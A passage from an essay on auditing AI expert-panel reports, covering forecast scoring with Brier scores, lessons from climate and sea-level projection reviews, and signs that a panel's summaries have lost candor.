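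The two safety reports are best read as showing that the evidence of help with planning and acquisition became stronger, while nobody had yet published a good test of whether a novice could do the laboratory work. The UN summary cannot extend this series because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists biotechnology as one of six fields that novices might misuse and makes no comparison with the internet. Ministers cannot tell from the panel's "may allow" whether the risk has risen or fallen since February.

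### Testing old forecasts

An audit can show that a series of reports is consistent, but checking whether the reports were right requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. The test that Zeke Hausfather and colleagues ran in 2020 on 17 temperature projections is a good example to follow. Ten of the projections matched the observed warming. After the researchers allowed for errors in the modellers' guesses about future emissions, which depend on economics and politics as well as physics, 14 matched.

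The adjustment divides warming by the extra heating that caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeller in 1990 projected 0.6°C of warming by 2020, assuming 1.2 watts per square metre of extra heating, and the real figures were 0.4°C and 0.8 watts. Although the projected warming was 50 per cent too high, the ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so the modeller understood the climate well but overestimated emissions. Similarly, the middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming by about half, largely because he expected higher emissions of methane and other industrial gases than occurred.

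AI forecasters could use the same approach. Someone who underestimated AI in 2021 may have expected companies to spend less on computing power than they did, or may have expected a given amount of computing power to produce less capable systems. The first mistake is about investment and the second is about the technology, so the next panel would learn something different from each. A body can only tell them apart later if it records the assumed spending beside each forecast.

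Nobody can test projections for 2100 in this way yet, so Andra Garner and colleagues (2018) compared sea-level projections from more than 70 studies published since the early 1980s. The central estimates had stayed fairly steady, but the upper ones had not. In studies that gave several estimates, the upper projections ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 metres in 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 metres after 2013. Individual studies generally had higher upper limits than the IPCC's reports. Garner and colleagues suggested that the IPCC might be reporting a different part of the probability range, or that consensus might favour cautious results. This comparison cannot show who is right, but an AI auditor could repeat it the day after a report comes out by comparing the report's range with those in the studies it cites.

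According to Smith, AI100's 2026 panel compared developments since 2021 with its predecessors' assessments, but Smith does not mention the panel scoring those assessments. One of the panel's main takeaways is that few people predicted where AI would be today. Readers cannot tell from this general admission of surprise which of the 2021 panel's judgements held up, and a later committee could not use it to see whether panels are improving.

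Forecasts can be scored only if someone can check them against outcomes. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores 0.04 (0.2²), one who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.81, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a report uses calibrated language instead of numerical probabilities, an auditor can check whether at least about two-thirds of its "likely" findings came true.

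Both methods require many forecasts. If a panel labels ten independent findings "likely" and each has a 66 per cent chance of being right, four or fewer will turn out to be right about one time in twelve. The UN panel would therefore need to pool several years' forecasts before anyone could fairly call it overconfident.

### Signs of lost candor

An auditor who has only the published reports can look for several warning signs:

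- a finding that is in the chapters but not in the summary, or that loses its number on the way;
- softer wording without a new study to explain it;
- a range that has narrowed although the authors cite no better evidence;
- a subject that has gone, with no note of who removed it;
- several years without a published correction.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so the pattern matters more than any one case. Suppose an audit finds 12 unexplained changes of wording on subjects that matter to AI companies, and ten of them soften the finding. If each change were equally likely to soften or sharpen the text, ten or more would soften it only about 2 per cent of the time (79 ÷ 4,096). The authors may have become more cautious about everything, which the auditor can check by counting the changes in each direction on subjects in which companies have no interest. If those went in both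 directions, the auditor has good reason to ask the authors for an explanation.

A single change between editions of the safety report can be hard to interpret. On the introductory page of the 2025 edition, the experts wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The 2026 page has no such sentence. The omission more likely reflects a rewrite of the page than a loss of candor, because the 2026 edition still describes wide disagreement among experts on loss of control.

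Other kinds of pressure leave no trace in a published report. Only drafts, comments and notes can show who asked for a change, whether the authors dropped a finding before any reviewer saw it, which studies they read and ignored, and whether a dissenting member was persuaded or gave up. The IPCC publishes its drafts and review comments, so researchers could count the revisions to its summaries. Anyone who saves the advance unedited version of the UN panel's September brief can make a similar, smaller check by comparing it with the edited version to see whether the editors changed only the grammar.
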